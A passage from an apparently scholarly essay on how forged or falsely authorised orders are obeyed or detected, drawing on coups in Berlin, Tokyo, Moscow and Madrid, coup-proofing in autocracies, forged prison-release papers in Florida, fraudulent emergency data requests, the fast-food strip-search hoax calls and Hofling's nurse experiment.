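Remer's companies and the palace guard needed little persuading, which supports the claim that obedience speeds up false orders. Remer's soldiers were on the streets about an hour after the alarm, and the Guards shut off the imperial palace in the middle of the night because the order carried their dead commander's seal. But the same habit of obedience also made the orders quick to reverse, because the men followed whichever recognised superior spoke last. Remer and the officers under Tanaka gave up their missions after one conversation each, without Hitler having to produce a document or Tanaka having to fight.

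Such a superior had to be alive, outside the conspirators' control and able to reach the troops. The Berlin conspirators left Hitler's telephone working. The Tokyo rebels cut off the emperor, but Tanaka's headquarters lay outside their cordon and they had no means of silencing it. They controlled only the division's headquarters, so an officer who checked an order with Mori's office might have received a false answer, but one who checked with the next level up would not. Malet, who had announced Napoleon's death, also failed because a headquarters remained outside his control. The same pattern appeared in a democracy in February 1981, when the king of Spain telephoned his commanders.

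Ordinary soldiers did not discover the deception in either city. The people who found out early could turn to someone outside their immediate chain of command, and their rank or connections made it easy to ask. Hagen had a contact at a ministry, Mizutani had the standing to walk into a higher headquarters, and Fromm could ring a field marshal. A private at a barrier in the government quarter had neither the rank nor the connections to do this, whatever he suspected. The obedience claim therefore fits him much better than it fits Hagen, who served in the same battalion.

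Quick correction also helps less when an order cannot be undone. The battalions in Berlin and Tokyo were able to march back to barracks. But Fromm's firing squad had finished before anyone could enforce Hitler's instruction to ignore him. In Paris, the army had already prepared to shoot its SS prisoners, and if the soldiers had obeyed for just a few more hours, Kluge's refusal would have come too late to save them.

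## How autocracies guard against unauthorised orders

The Berlin and Tokyo plots failed because people outside the plotters' control could still give orders to the troops. A ruler who expects a coup can arrange for this in advance by making sure that no one can move troops through a single officer, ministry or telephone line. The suspicion claim is most convincing here because it rests on working controls and not just on an atmosphere of distrust. But rulers built most of these controls to restrain disloyal commanders, so any protection against forgers is a by-product and varies a good deal from one control to the next.

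### The commissar's signature

In 1918 the new Soviet government needed trained officers, and many of those available had served the tsar. It therefore placed commissars, its political agents, beside commanders. *On Military Commissars and Members of Military Councils* (Trotsky, 1918) required the commissar to receive reports and dispatches together with the commander and to countersign the commander's orders. Orders from Military Councils, the committees that ran larger formations, were valid only if at least one commissar had signed them.

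Red Army commissars held this power in three periods. The first ran from 1918 until the mid-1920s, when the army moved towards one-man command. Stalin brought the commissars back in May 1937, during his purge of the officers, and abolished them again in August 1940. He restored them in July 1941, after the first defeats by Germany, and abolished them permanently in 1942. Between these periods the army still had political officers, but they served under the commander, who could sign orders alone.

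A commissar would have made Malet's coup attempt in Paris harder. Colonel Soulier was ill and alone when he accepted the forged papers, and his subordinates then obeyed their real colonel. Under Trotsky's rules, a commissar who answered to different superiors would also have read the papers. Malet might still have succeeded, but only by fooling both men. The countersignature works best against a lone impostor or a forger who can copy only one man's signature.

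Requiring a commissar's signature gives much less protection when conspirators send orders through official channels. By Trotsky's definition, the commissar's signature on an operational order meant that the commander had military reasons for it and not counter-revolutionary ones. The commissar was vouching for the motives of a man he worked with every day. If conspirators sent an order from a real headquarters, he and the commander read the same telegram, and it looked genuine to both. A staff that controls the ruler's office can also add a commissar's name as easily as a general's.

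The decree required a commissar to sign orders before they went out, but this check could make a forgery with both signatures more effective. Once a commissar had signed, the order had "the force of law" and soldiers had to obey it "at any cost". A commissar who tolerated disobedience faced dismissal and prosecution. These rules made it very dangerous to question an order after it went out.

### Rival guards and separate lines to the ruler

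Plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power there and was still president when RAND analyst Quinlivan (1999) asked in *Coup-Proofing* how he, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family had lasted so long. Quinlivan found that all three regimes gave the most sensitive posts to relatives or members of a trusted group, kept a second army beside the regular one, and ran several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

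The second army has to be near the capital, with heavy weapons, and it should report to the ruler through a chain of command outside the defence ministry. The Saudi National Guard has key garrisons between the capital and the regular army, whose bases lie towards the borders. A forger who gained control of the defence ministry's teleprinters, as Stauffenberg's group did with those of the Reserve Army, could order the regular brigades to march on Riyadh. But the Guard does not take orders from that ministry, and it would be in their way.

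This protects against a misused channel by limiting the damage after officers of the regular brigades have obeyed, but it doesn't make them any more likely to check. Some controls don't depend on anyone's judgement. The Saudi air force often restricts fuel on training flights, and a pilot without enough fuel to reach the palace can't bomb it, even if he thinks his orders are genuine.

A Washington Institute analysis of Saddam's Iraq similarly concluded that headquarters officers could plan and even launch a coup, but could not sustain it against disciplined regime forces without combat units close to Baghdad. The conspirators in the Bendlerblock had the same difficulty. They had a teleprinter room but very few troops who knew they were taking part in a coup.

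Rival forces can also give a ruler time. When Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to succeed him. Rifaat commanded four brigades, the largest force in Damascus. Asad brought other units into the capital, and the two sides faced each other from late February 1984 until the end of March, when the brothers met and Rifaat backed down. Quinlivan's account includes no forged orders, but a ruler's illness is a good opportunity to issue false orders in his name, and a deadlock of several weeks gives him a chance to recover and disown them.

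Iraq's experience supports having several security agencies. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the ruling Baath Party's security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup despite poor organisation and little political support. Quinlivan attributes this to his position as the regime's only security chief. Anyone who reported suspicions through the security service would have been reporting to the plotter. The regime then increased the number of agencies. One of them, the Military Security Service, had 5,000 men, enough to put agents in every formation and at every level of the army.

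These agencies give the ruler several independent sources of information, but the recipient of an order may have no way to use them. An agent in a tank battalion can tell Baghdad that the tanks are moving, but the battalion's commander may have no one there to ask whether they should be. Asad mostly rang his subordinates, and according to a biographer quoted by Quinlivan, perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to ring him. A brigadier who heard the president's voice on the telephone could not call back to check. He could ask one of the security chiefs, but that would help only if that chief was not behind the call.

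Separate chains of command also make strange orders look normal. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard, Saddam's parallel army, had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. An officer in such a system cannot treat an order as suspicious just because it bypassed the usual people, and a chief of staff who isn't told about real operations cannot confidently denounce a false one.

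### Saddam Hussein and the movement of troops

Saddam also restricted what his regular officers could do with their own units. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011), a study of how political leaders intervene in their armies, describes a set of "worst practices" that protect a ruler but ruin his army. The ruler promotes officers for loyalty, limits training, and restricts communication up and down the ranks and between units. He also centralises decisions and narrows whatever authority he leaves to commanders. Iraq had almost all of these practices in place when it invaded Iran in September 1980. One of Saddam's generals recalled him saying that the army was "like a pet tiger". His party militia, the Popular Army, had 250,000 members that year, slightly more than the regular forces.

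Fear of a coup also limited realistic exercises, according to a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, because armed units marching inside the country could serve as a pretext for one. The fear was reasonable, since the Berlin conspirators tried to pass off their false alarm of 15 July 1944 as an exercise. They could attempt this because German units did hold exercises. Where troops hardly ever move without the ruler's permission, people who see a column of tanks on the road can suspect a coup without examining any document.

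Requiring the ruler's permission works against forged papers, impostors and misused communications lines, provided that the forger cannot imitate that permission. If he can, he gains far more than he would in a looser system, because the permission is all that everybody is waiting for. A commander who may not talk to neighbouring units also cannot check whether they have received the same order.

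Saddam's choice of officers fits the obedience claim very well. According to a study that Talmadge quotes, promotion depended on "political reliability and unquestioned obedience to orders". Saddam made some lieutenant colonels major generals and gave them divisions, although they had never held the commands in between. These men owed him their rank and had little experience to help them judge whether an order was odd. Obedience was not total, however. In 1980 a division commander told Saddam that a good officer had missed promotion only because he was outside the party, and Saddam gave way.

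Both claims are therefore true of Saddam's army. He picked commanders who would not question orders, then surrounded them with agents and rival troops whose job was to be suspicious. Because the agents and rival troops provide the protection, such a system can be quite safe for the ruler even if nearly every recipient of a forged order would obey it. The system is weak wherever they are not watching.

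The restrictions also did Iraq serious harm. The war with Iran was mostly a stalemate for six years. Around 1986 Saddam began to favour competence in an enlarged Republican Guard, and in the first half of 1988 Iraq recovered nearly all the ground it had lost in the previous five years. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, traces the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats against him. Saddam still worried about coups, however. Quinlivan notes that one Guard division apparently stayed in or near Baghdad throughout the ground war of 1991.

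### The chairman of China's military commission

China's army, the People's Liberation Army, still has political commissars. At each level of command, an officer in charge of operations works beside a commissar, who chairs the unit's Communist Party committee. In the ground forces the commissar is often second in command, while in the navy he and the party committee have the final say. At least two senior people would therefore normally see a forged order to a Chinese unit, much as they would have in the Red Army of 1918.

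The Central Military Commission is at the top of China's armed forces. Its chairman, Xi Jinping, has final authority over its decisions under what Chinese officials call the chairman responsibility system. A vice-chairman cannot start an operation on his own authority, however famous he is. This rule would expose an order like the Valkyrie telex, in which a retired field marshal announced his own appointment as commander-in-chief. It does not protect against an aide who can speak in the chairman's name, because everyone below the chairman has to accept his word.

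Xi has removed most of the commission's members. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission; Miao Hua, who had run its political work; and the political commissars of the army and the navy. The leadership had thus lost trust in some of the men responsible for supervising other officers' loyalty.

Investigations of Zhang Youxia, another vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, followed in January 2026, according to CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026). In July Xi appointed a new head of anti-corruption work in the armed forces, during what The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China’s army* (2026) called the country's biggest military purge in half a century. Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August,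 which left it with two active members out of seven, one of them Xi, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026).

On 21 September the Politburo decided to expel Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the party, though the Central Committee still had to confirm the decision at a plenary session. The military had already dismissed them. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), accuses them of disloyalty, taking huge bribes and forming "self-serving cliques", and says their cases will go to military prosecutors. Two days later, The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that key posts were still vacant. It judged that the purge had strengthened Xi's control but raised doubts about the army's readiness for war.

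None of the published charges involves a forged order, so any effect on forgery has to be inferred. With fewer powerful generals, a false order in a general's name should carry less weight. But there are also fewer people who could contradict a false order in Xi's name. Officers may not know the voices or signatures of those filling the vacant posts. And after a purge for forming cliques, an officer might hesitate to ring a friend at another headquarters to ask whether he has received the same strange message.

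### What the number of coups can show

Much of the quantitative research on coups supports the suspicion claim up to a point. Powell (2017) cites several studies that found rival military forces make coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, accepts that sophisticated coup-proofing helps rulers stay in office longer, but finds that the risk of a coup remains high even for those who last. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) add that the best precautions depend on whether the plotters are elite officers or lower-ranking combat officers.

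Even the most favourable of these results is indirect evidence about forged orders. Rival guards may prevent coups because plotters expect to lose the fight, in which case no recipient has checked an order. Such guards also do little to deter a swindler who wants money rather than power, such as Pavlenko with his false construction unit. The figures make it likely that coup-proofing helps against forgeries meant to bring tanks into the capital, but they provide very little evidence about other forgeries.

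### The border commands on 22 June 1941

An army that waits for the centre's permission can also fail to act on true information. By June 1941 Stalin had received many warnings of a German attack from his own spies, foreign governments and German deserters. He suspected that some were British attempts to drag him into the war, and he feared that a nervous Soviet officer would give Hitler an excuse to invade. Border commanders therefore had strict instructions not to respond to provocations.

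Late on 21 June the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of the general staff, Georgy Zhukov, persuaded Stalin to approve an alert, which went out at about half past midnight. The alert warned of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June and ordered troops to be ready, but it repeated the warning about provocations and forbade any other measures without special orders. The Germans attacked a little after three. Many units had not yet received the alert, and some that had were unsure what it allowed them to do.

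Ivan Boldin, deputy commander of the Western district, recalled in his memoirs that Timoshenko rang district headquarters repeatedly that morning. Boldin told him that German aircraft were bombing Soviet troops and towns, and Timoshenko answered that the district must take no action without Moscow's consent. In a widely repeated German account, signallers overheard a Soviet unit report that it was under fire and ask what to do. Its headquarters replied that the unit must be insane and asked why the message was not in code.

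The question about the code was sensible, because anyone with a radio can send a false message in plain language, and German commandos in Soviet uniforms were operating behind the border. But the headquarters was testing the authenticity of a true report while the enemy was already shooting, which is the "mirror image" that Byman and colleagues warned of.

The requirement to get Moscow's permission was only one of several causes of the harm. The commissar's countersignature was not among them, because the Red Army had abolished it ten months earlier. Stalin had killed or imprisoned many experienced commanders, the army was in the middle of a reorganisation, and German saboteurs and bombers had cut telephone lines. In July a firing squad shot Dmitry Pavlov, the commander of the Western district, for the collapse of his front, and other generals could conclude that waiting for orders might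 be as deadly as acting without them.

### Written orders in August 1991

On 19 August 1991 a committee of senior Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that it was taking over. He was healthy, and they were holding him at his holiday home in Crimea. The Soviet Union had plenty of overlapping agencies, but the committee included the heads of the three that controlled most of the armed men: the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the KGB, the security service. An officer who asked any of the three for confirmation would have received it. As in Berlin in 1944, the orders came from real offices over real lines, but the senders falsely claimed the right to give them.

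During the August 1991 coup attempt, the army at first obeyed its minister and sent tanks into Moscow, but the conspirators had more trouble getting soldiers to use force. The Russian journalist Alexander Golts, in The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), attributes this to what had happened to officers in the previous three years. In 1989 General Igor Rodionov carried out a Kremlin order to break up a peaceful demonstration in Tbilisi, the Georgian capital, and was made the scapegoat when civilians died. Alexander Lebed, a paratroop commander, later said that from 1988 his orders to use troops against civilians came only by telephone, never in writing, and that Gorbachev then acted as if he had no idea how the troops had got there.

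In August 1991 the Soviet coup plotters refused to put their orders to use force in writing, to avoid leaving evidence. Their officers suspected that the army would take the blame again. On the evening of the 19th a deputy defence minister ordered Pavel Grachev, the commander of the airborne troops, to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia and leader of the resistance. Grachev later said that he and all his deputies refused, although they knew they would face a military tribunal if the plotters won. He then rang the commander of Alpha, the KGB's special forces unit, who also agreed not to carry out the arrest.

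The obedience claim predicts that subordinates who have seen harsh punishments will obey without asking for proof. These officers had seen the state punish a man for obeying, and they had learned to want a signature. The first section's model omitted this risk because it assumed that a subordinate loses nothing by obeying a genuine order. The severity of punishment alone therefore predicts little about whether people will check orders. Much depends on whether the ruler punishes those who ask for proof or those who obeyed an order he now denies giving.

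However, they mainly wanted protection from blame. Grachev did not doubt the deputy minister's identity. A rule requiring written orders would still stop some forgers, because a telephone call would no longer be enough. But it would not stop a forged document. An officer who wants a written order chiefly to show to a court has little reason to examine it closely, since a convincing forgery might protect him nearly as well as a real order.

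Grachev may also have hesitated out of self-interest. He had met KGB planners twice in the two weeks before the coup. On the day of the coup, he sent a battalion to the Russian parliament, let the plotters believe it had taken control of the building, and told Yeltsin it had come to protect him. Golts thinks he wanted above all to end up on the winning side. If so, he would have hesitated even with a signed order.

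The Soviet Union had also changed since Stalin's time. By 1991, an elected congress had investigated the deaths in Tbilisi, newspapers had discussed who was responsible, and Yeltsin offered officers another lawful authority to follow. Rodionov's treatment frightened other generals partly because people could now ask publicly who had given the order. The Soviet troops who shot demonstrators at Novocherkassk in 1962 had no such inquiry to fear. Golts counts that massacre among the many times officers simply obeyed their superiors.

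## Forged and borrowed authority in democracies

Ten years before Grachev refused to arrest Yeltsin, Spanish officers had to decide whether their king had approved a coup. Spain had been a democracy for only a few years, and these officers had trained under the dictatorship of General Franco, who ruled from the civil war until his death in 1975. Many of them probably shared the view, which Muñoz Bolaños (2012) finds in military academies from Zaragoza to West Point, that an officer owes his loyalty to the nation and not to the government of the day. An officer who believed this might ignore a prime minister, but he was much less likely to ignore King Juan Carlos, his commander-in-chief and Franco's chosen successor.

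### The king's name in Madrid

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and members of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police, stormed the lower house of parliament and took the deputies and the cabinet hostage. In Valencia, Lieutenant General Jaime Milans del Bosch, commander of the Third Military Region, put tanks on the streets. The third leader was General Alfonso Armada, the army's deputy chief of staff and once the king's tutor and secretary. All three claimed to speak for the king. According to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026), nobody has proved that the king had agreed.

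In Madrid the plotters needed the Brunete Armoured Division, which was based around the capital. That afternoon Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada told its senior officers that an operation with the king's support was about to begin. He said Milans would take care of his own region and Armada would be at the Zarzuela, the royal palace. He had no written order from the king, so the officers had only his word and the names he mentioned.

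They later disagreed about how many of them had believed him. In a statement reported in ABC's *El presidente denegó la lectura de un informe sobre el terrorismo*, Colonel Cervantes said that everyone present thought the king backed the operation. General Joaquín Yusti, the division's artillery commander, told the court that the story had seemed abnormal and that some officers doubted it. Yusti is perhaps the better witness, because a defence lawyer had asked for Cervantes's statement to be read, and it helped the defence to show that the officers thought they were obeying the king.

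ABC's *El general Yusti asegura que Pardo Zancada pidió ayuda desde el Congreso* (1982) reports that, amid those doubts, Yusti suggested asking the captain general, who was the regional commander in Madrid and the division's direct superior. General Torres Rojas and Colonel San Martín, who both later stood trial, replied that Milans would see to that. Yet they also suggested that the division's commander, General José Juste, call the palace to confirm the story.

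This was a strange proposal for conspirators to make unless they expected Armada to be at the Zarzuela when the call came. According to the prosecutor's account, summarised in *Historia de una ambición*, Armada had promised Tejero that he would be there when the Civil Guards entered parliament. The two officers may also have believed that the king approved. Either way, they steered Juste away from a superior outside the plot and towards a telephone line that an accomplice was supposed to be watching.

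Juste put the division on alert before the attack on parliament and before anyone had confirmed anything. In ten or fifteen minutes his staff adapted an existing emergency plan, Diana, into orders to occupy radio stations, newspapers and other points in the city, much as the Berlin conspirators had adapted Valkyrie. A lieutenant colonel in the cavalry regiment sent to the state broadcaster said afterwards that the orders departed completely from Diana. But the orders had come from the regiment's usual superiors, and three squadrons set out. At about ten to seven the colonel of engineers received the password "Monday", which put his orders into effect. One of his units reached a radio station and asked the director to play music and broadcast no news.

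### "That changes the situation"

In many retellings, Juste calls the palace, but Sabino Fernández Campo, the secretary general of the royal household, said that he had called Juste. According to his statement in Diario 16's *Sumario del 23-F* (1981), he called with the king's agreement to ask about the mood in the division. Juste asked whether Armada was there, and Fernández Campo said no. Juste then asked whether they were expecting him, and Fernández Campo answered that he was neither there nor expected. Juste replied, "Ah, that changes the situation."

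If Fernández Campo was right about who placed the call, Juste had set a division in motion on a major's word and checked only when the palace happened to ring. Still, his question about Armada was a good one, because it sounded innocent and tested a detail of Pardo Zancada's story that was either true or false. Asking whether the king supported the operation would have been awkward if the answer was yes, and might have drawn an evasive reply. Yusti testified that once they knew Armada was not at the Zarzuela, Juste recalled the units that had left and kept the others in barracks, and all of them obeyed.

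The palace also learned from the conversation that somebody was using the king's name. At about seven Armada offered to come to the Zarzuela and explain to the king what was happening. The king told him to stay where he was, and Fernández Campo said this was because of what Juste had just asked. The first section's model includes only what a recipient learns from a check, but this check also let the supposed sender keep out the man who was supposed to be answering for him. Had Armada arrived before that call, the next doubtful general to ring the palace might have heard him confirm the story. Papers released in 2026 confirm that the king ordered Armada kept away, according to Spain in English (2026).

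At half past seven Juste telephoned Armada at army headquarters and told him that officers in the division were invoking his name. Armada, who was sitting in his own chief's office, disowned their use of it. Although he was a conspirator, he also gave the correct answer, presumably because a lie would have exposed him.

### How much depended on the king

Tejero was holding the prime minister and the defence minister at gunpoint, so the usual lawful authorities could not be reached. Senior civil servants formed a temporary administration from the ministries' second rank, but first asked the Zarzuela for consent. The king and his secretary spent the evening telephoning the regional commanders, and the king spoke to each one himself.

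In his memoirs Juan Carlos says that half of them favoured joining the coup but would not go against him. The 153 documents that the Spanish government declassified in February 2026 include no transcript of these calls, so the claim rests on his word, and he has an interest in appearing important. The plotters also seem to have thought he was important, though. An unsigned assessment among the papers lists their first mistake as leaving the king free and treating him as a gentleman.

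If the memoirs are even roughly right, those generals refrained from a coup out of personal obedience to the king. His calls worked much as Hitler's telephone call to Major Remer had in Berlin. In both cases, the listener recognised a commander he already wanted to obey. Spain's constitution led the king to answer in favour of democracy, but it had little to do with why the officers asked him for orders. With a different king, or with Armada beside this one, the same habit of obedience could have led them to support a coup.

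The king was the main safeguard, but Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain general whom Yusti had wanted to consult, also ordered the cavalry back from the broadcasting centre. Quintana Lacaci was one level above Juste, was reachable all afternoon, and could have independently told him whether the written orders were real. Colonel Cervantes said that Juste never rang him to ask.

Confirmation also didn't stop people who weren't deceived. When Fernández Campo told Tejero to give up, Tejero said he took orders only from Milans. Fernández Campo then asked why he had invoked the king's name, and Tejero hung up without answering. At about eight, Milans told the king that he was at his orders, but he left his troops on the streets. The king's broadcast went out at 1:12 a.m., and at 1:20 he still had to order Milans to withdraw the troops. Pardo Zancada had meanwhile slipped out with 113 military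 policemen to join Tejero in parliament, long after his own general knew the truth.

### Two releases in Florida

In 2013, the Franklin Correctional Institution in Florida released two men serving life sentences for murder because, according to forged court papers, their sentences had ended. Joseph Jenkins left on 27 September and Charles Walker on 8 October. Each man's file contained a forged motion, in which a prosecutor supposedly asked the court to correct an "illegal" sentence, and an order granting the motion and reducing the life sentence to fifteen years, with the forged signature of Chief Circuit Judge Belvin Perry.

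ABA Journal's *Prison releases 2 convicted murderers after forged court documents reduce their sentences* reports that the forgers got the papers filed with the clerk of courts in Orange County, whose office apparently processed them like any other filing. By the time the prison acted on the forged papers, they were part of a genuine court record and had come through a real official channel.

Michael Crews, the head of the state corrections department, said that both releases had followed the department's policy and procedure, according to The Washington Times (2013). The procedure was the problem, because staff could confirm that the court's file contained a release order but evidently did not have to ask Judge Perry whether he had made it. Perry told reporters that there had been several red flags, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. One might have been the request itself, since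 prosecutors rarely ask to shorten a murderer's sentence.

Fear does not explain why clerks didn't ring the judge's chambers, since a call would have risked a moment's irritation at most. But almost every order in the pile was genuine, and nobody had asked the clerks to doubt any of them, so even that small risk was enough to prevent a call. These officials closely match the suspicion claim's description of people who check a document but not who issued it.

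Afterwards Crews told Florida's judges that prison officials would verify early releases with the judge, instead of only with the clerk's office. This compulsory call-back bypasses the office that had let the forgeries through. The two escapes understate the need for it. According to the ABA Journal's *7 prisoners may have used phony court papers in escape attempts*, as many as seven prisoners may have tried forged papers, and two more had been about to win their release from the same prison.

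### Emergency requests to technology companies

American technology companies usually want a subpoena or a court order before they give a customer's details to the police. In an emergency, such as a kidnapping, the police can ask for the data at once. These emergency data requests skip normal judicial oversight and rely on trust between companies and the authorities, according to Biometric Update's *FBI issues warning about fake emergency data requests used to acquire PII*. Criminals have abused that trust by sending false requests from hacked police and government email accounts, so the address on the request is genuine.

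The main official warning is the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests*, a notice to private companies dated 4 November 2024. It reports a rise in posts about the fraud on criminal forums as of that August. One seller claimed in March 2024 to control government email accounts from more than 25 countries. A criminal's advertisement is poor evidence of what he can deliver, and the notice gives no total for successful frauds or for people whose data leaked, so a market exists but the scale of the fraud is unknown. According to Krebs on Security (2024), a site that reports on cybercrime, the FBI also urged police forces and governments worldwide to secure their email systems. Heise's *Targeting user data* describes a similar fraud in Germany, aimed at the police.

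Some of the false requests said that a person would suffer greatly or die unless the company answered immediately. An employee handling such a request may believe that a child will die while he looks up a telephone number to verify it. This belief can keep him from checking as effectively as a general's threat of prison could, and it is more likely to stop a humane employee than a callous one.

Companies can still refuse, as PayPal did when a request cited a child-trafficking investigation and supplied a case number and a legal code. The FBI advises reviewers to be suspicious of urgency, to check whether the legal language fits the country supposedly asking, and to contact both the sender and the originating authority if they have doubts. Contacting the authority matters more, because a reply to the sender's address may reach only the person who broke into it.

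### A voice on the restaurant telephone

A man repeatedly called American fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer investigating a theft, and persuaded managers to strip-search employees or customers. Acree (2009), writing for the Kentucky Court of Appeals in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*, dates the calls to between 1994 and 2004 and says the caller succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone. A podcast page, *McDonalds Strip Search Scam*, has the fullest count, at least 68 stores in 32 states by April 2004, but only 17 of those are McDonald's, so its total may be too low. Both figures count only restaurants where somebody obeyed, and the number of managers who hung up is unknown.

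The last well-known case took place in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. The caller gave a description that Donna Summers, an assistant manager, thought fitted Louise Ogborn, an eighteen-year-old employee. Summers told Ogborn she could be searched in the office or at the police station after an arrest. She took Ogborn's clothes and telephone and kept her in the office for more than three hours, although Ogborn objected and asked to leave. At the caller's suggestion, Summers sent for her fiancé, Walter Nix, to guard Ogborn. Nix followed the caller's instructions for nearly two hours and sexually assaulted her.

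The caller had no uniform, no document and no power over anyone in the building. He had to deceive one manager by voice, and her authority over the restaurant's hourly workers then secured much of the obedience he needed. Acree writes that Ogborn faced both the false claim of police authority and "the real authority of her supervisors". Malet gained a cohort of a thousand men in the same way, by fooling its colonel.

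Two of those workers resisted. Jason Bradley, a cook whom Summers had called in to watch Ogborn, spoke to the caller, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. Nobody punished him, but he told no one outside. Later Tom Simms, a maintenance man, took the phone, and he and several other employees decided the call was a fraud. Summers's supervisor then came in and called the police. Unlike the people who uncovered the false orders in Berlin and Tokyo, Simms had no rank or connections. He seems to have needed only a fresh look at what the others had agreed to step by step.

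The expert witnesses agreed that the hoaxes worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority, a view with a long history in laboratory studies of obedience. That can't be the whole explanation, since Bradley and Simms heard the same voice. Unlike Voigt's soldiers in 1906, none of these managers had drilled under a code that threatened them with prison for questioning an officer. The Associated Press' *Hoax involving strip-search calls crosses country* reported that some of them faced criminal charges for complying, so any legal risk came from obeying the caller.

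### Major Hering's question

A democratic military can also punish someone for asking whether an order is legitimate. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles for the United States Air Force. After class he asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* quotes him as saying he had assumed there were some checks and balances to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim. The Air Force removed him from the class. He appealed for two years with a lawyer but eventually had to leave the service.

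Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), which firmly sides with Hering, argues that missile crews learned not to ask questions and that the Air Force's screening for "human reliability" was supposed to weed out those who did. The Air Force had a serious reason to discourage questions. A threat to retaliate within minutes is much less credible if each officer with a key may first judge the president's state of mind, which a major stationed underground has no good way to do.

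Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, not whether it was forged. The Air Force ended his career over that question, although it requires missile crews to compare codes to authenticate a launch order and two officers to act together. A genuine order from a deranged president would have passed these checks. His case is therefore weak evidence that American officers could not check who had sent an order. It is better evidence that subordinates may have trouble telling permitted questions from forbidden ones, as Fusu perhaps did when he treated a request for confirmation as a plea for mercy. A trainee who saw Hering leave might have concluded that it was safest to ask nothing.

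The penalty was also far milder than the ones Piquerel listed for his judges in 1812. Hering lost his profession, but he kept his liberty and was able to tell journalists about it. His C, in the first section's terms, was high for a man who loved his job but very low compared with what a Soviet officer might have expected under Stalin.

### How the deceptions came to light

In Madrid, the kinds of institutions that are supposed to give a free country its advantage, such as courts, newspapers and rival offices, were of limited help. The radio carried the attack on parliament live, so the whole country knew at once that something was wrong, but Juste could not tell from the sound of gunfire whose side the king was on. Spain's intelligence service might have given warning, but according to one of its own reports, at least six of its officers either knew of the coup beforehand or planned operational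 support for it. Only one of these officers was convicted.

In Florida, both fugitives also went undetected at a second public office, the Orange County jail. Three days after leaving prison, each man registered there as a felon, filling in the forms and giving his fingerprints, according to the Associated Press' *2 Killers Registered As Felons After Their Escape*. Jail staff were recording where released prisoners lived and had no reason to ask whether they should have been released. The authorities discovered the forgeries on 15 October, eighteen days after Jenkins walked out. Prosecutors and prisons across the state then reviewed other releases, and the story ran nationally. Police arrested both men at a motel in Panama City the following weekend, after a close associate led investigators to them.

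The press did better at exposing the false data requests. Krebs on Security described the fraud on 29 March 2022, more than two and a half years before the FBI's notice. In the meantime, prosecutors charged two men with hacking a federal drug agency's portal and alleged that they belonged to a group that specialised in such requests. Such an early warning is hard to imagine in Pavlenko's Soviet Union, where the newspapers did not even report his trial. But the warning gave companies only general advice, which employees still had to apply to each urgent request they received.

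The restaurant calls are the case that reflects worst on open societies. Each deception ended within hours, but the series went on for about a decade, roughly twice as long as Pavlenko's last enterprise escaped notice. Before the Mount Washington call, McDonald's was already defending at least four lawsuits over earlier hoaxes, and its legal department had documented them. The appeals court held that the evidence supported the conclusions that management had consciously decided not to train or warn restaurant staff, and that a proper warning would have prevented further successful hoaxes. McDonald's said that it had given guidance on several occasions, and quoted a manual that told staff never to search anyone and to call the local police. Following that instruction would have ended the call in minutes, but the manager on duty had to know about it.

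Nix went to prison, Summers accepted a misdemeanour conviction, and a jury acquitted David Stewart, the Florida security guard whom prosecutors had accused of making the call. Another jury awarded Ogborn about $6.1 million, which the appeals court upheld. It also awarded damages to Summers because her employer had not warned her about the calls, though the appeals court reduced them. Awards of this size give a company a strong reason to warn its managers, but the verdict came in 2007, three years after the calls had stopped.

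## Experiments on obeying and checking instructions

Nearly thirty years before the strip-search calls began, the American psychiatrist Charles Hofling tested whether nurses would follow a dangerous order from an unknown caller on the telephone. Experimenters can put many people in the same position and then change one thing about it, which is never possible with historical events. Hofling put the nurses in the same position but did not vary it.

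### The doctor on the telephone

In a study Hofling published in 1966, a man calling himself Dr Smith rang 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each one to find a drug called Astroten and give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules banned telephone orders for medication, and the drug was not on the ward's stock list. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 set out to give the pills, which were harmless, before a hidden observer stopped them.

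Only one nurse asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. Interviewers spoke to the nurses within about half an hour. Of the 21 who complied, about half had not noticed the overdose, and the rest assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Checking therefore carried a real but small penalty, and a call from a stranger was too common to make the nurses suspicious.

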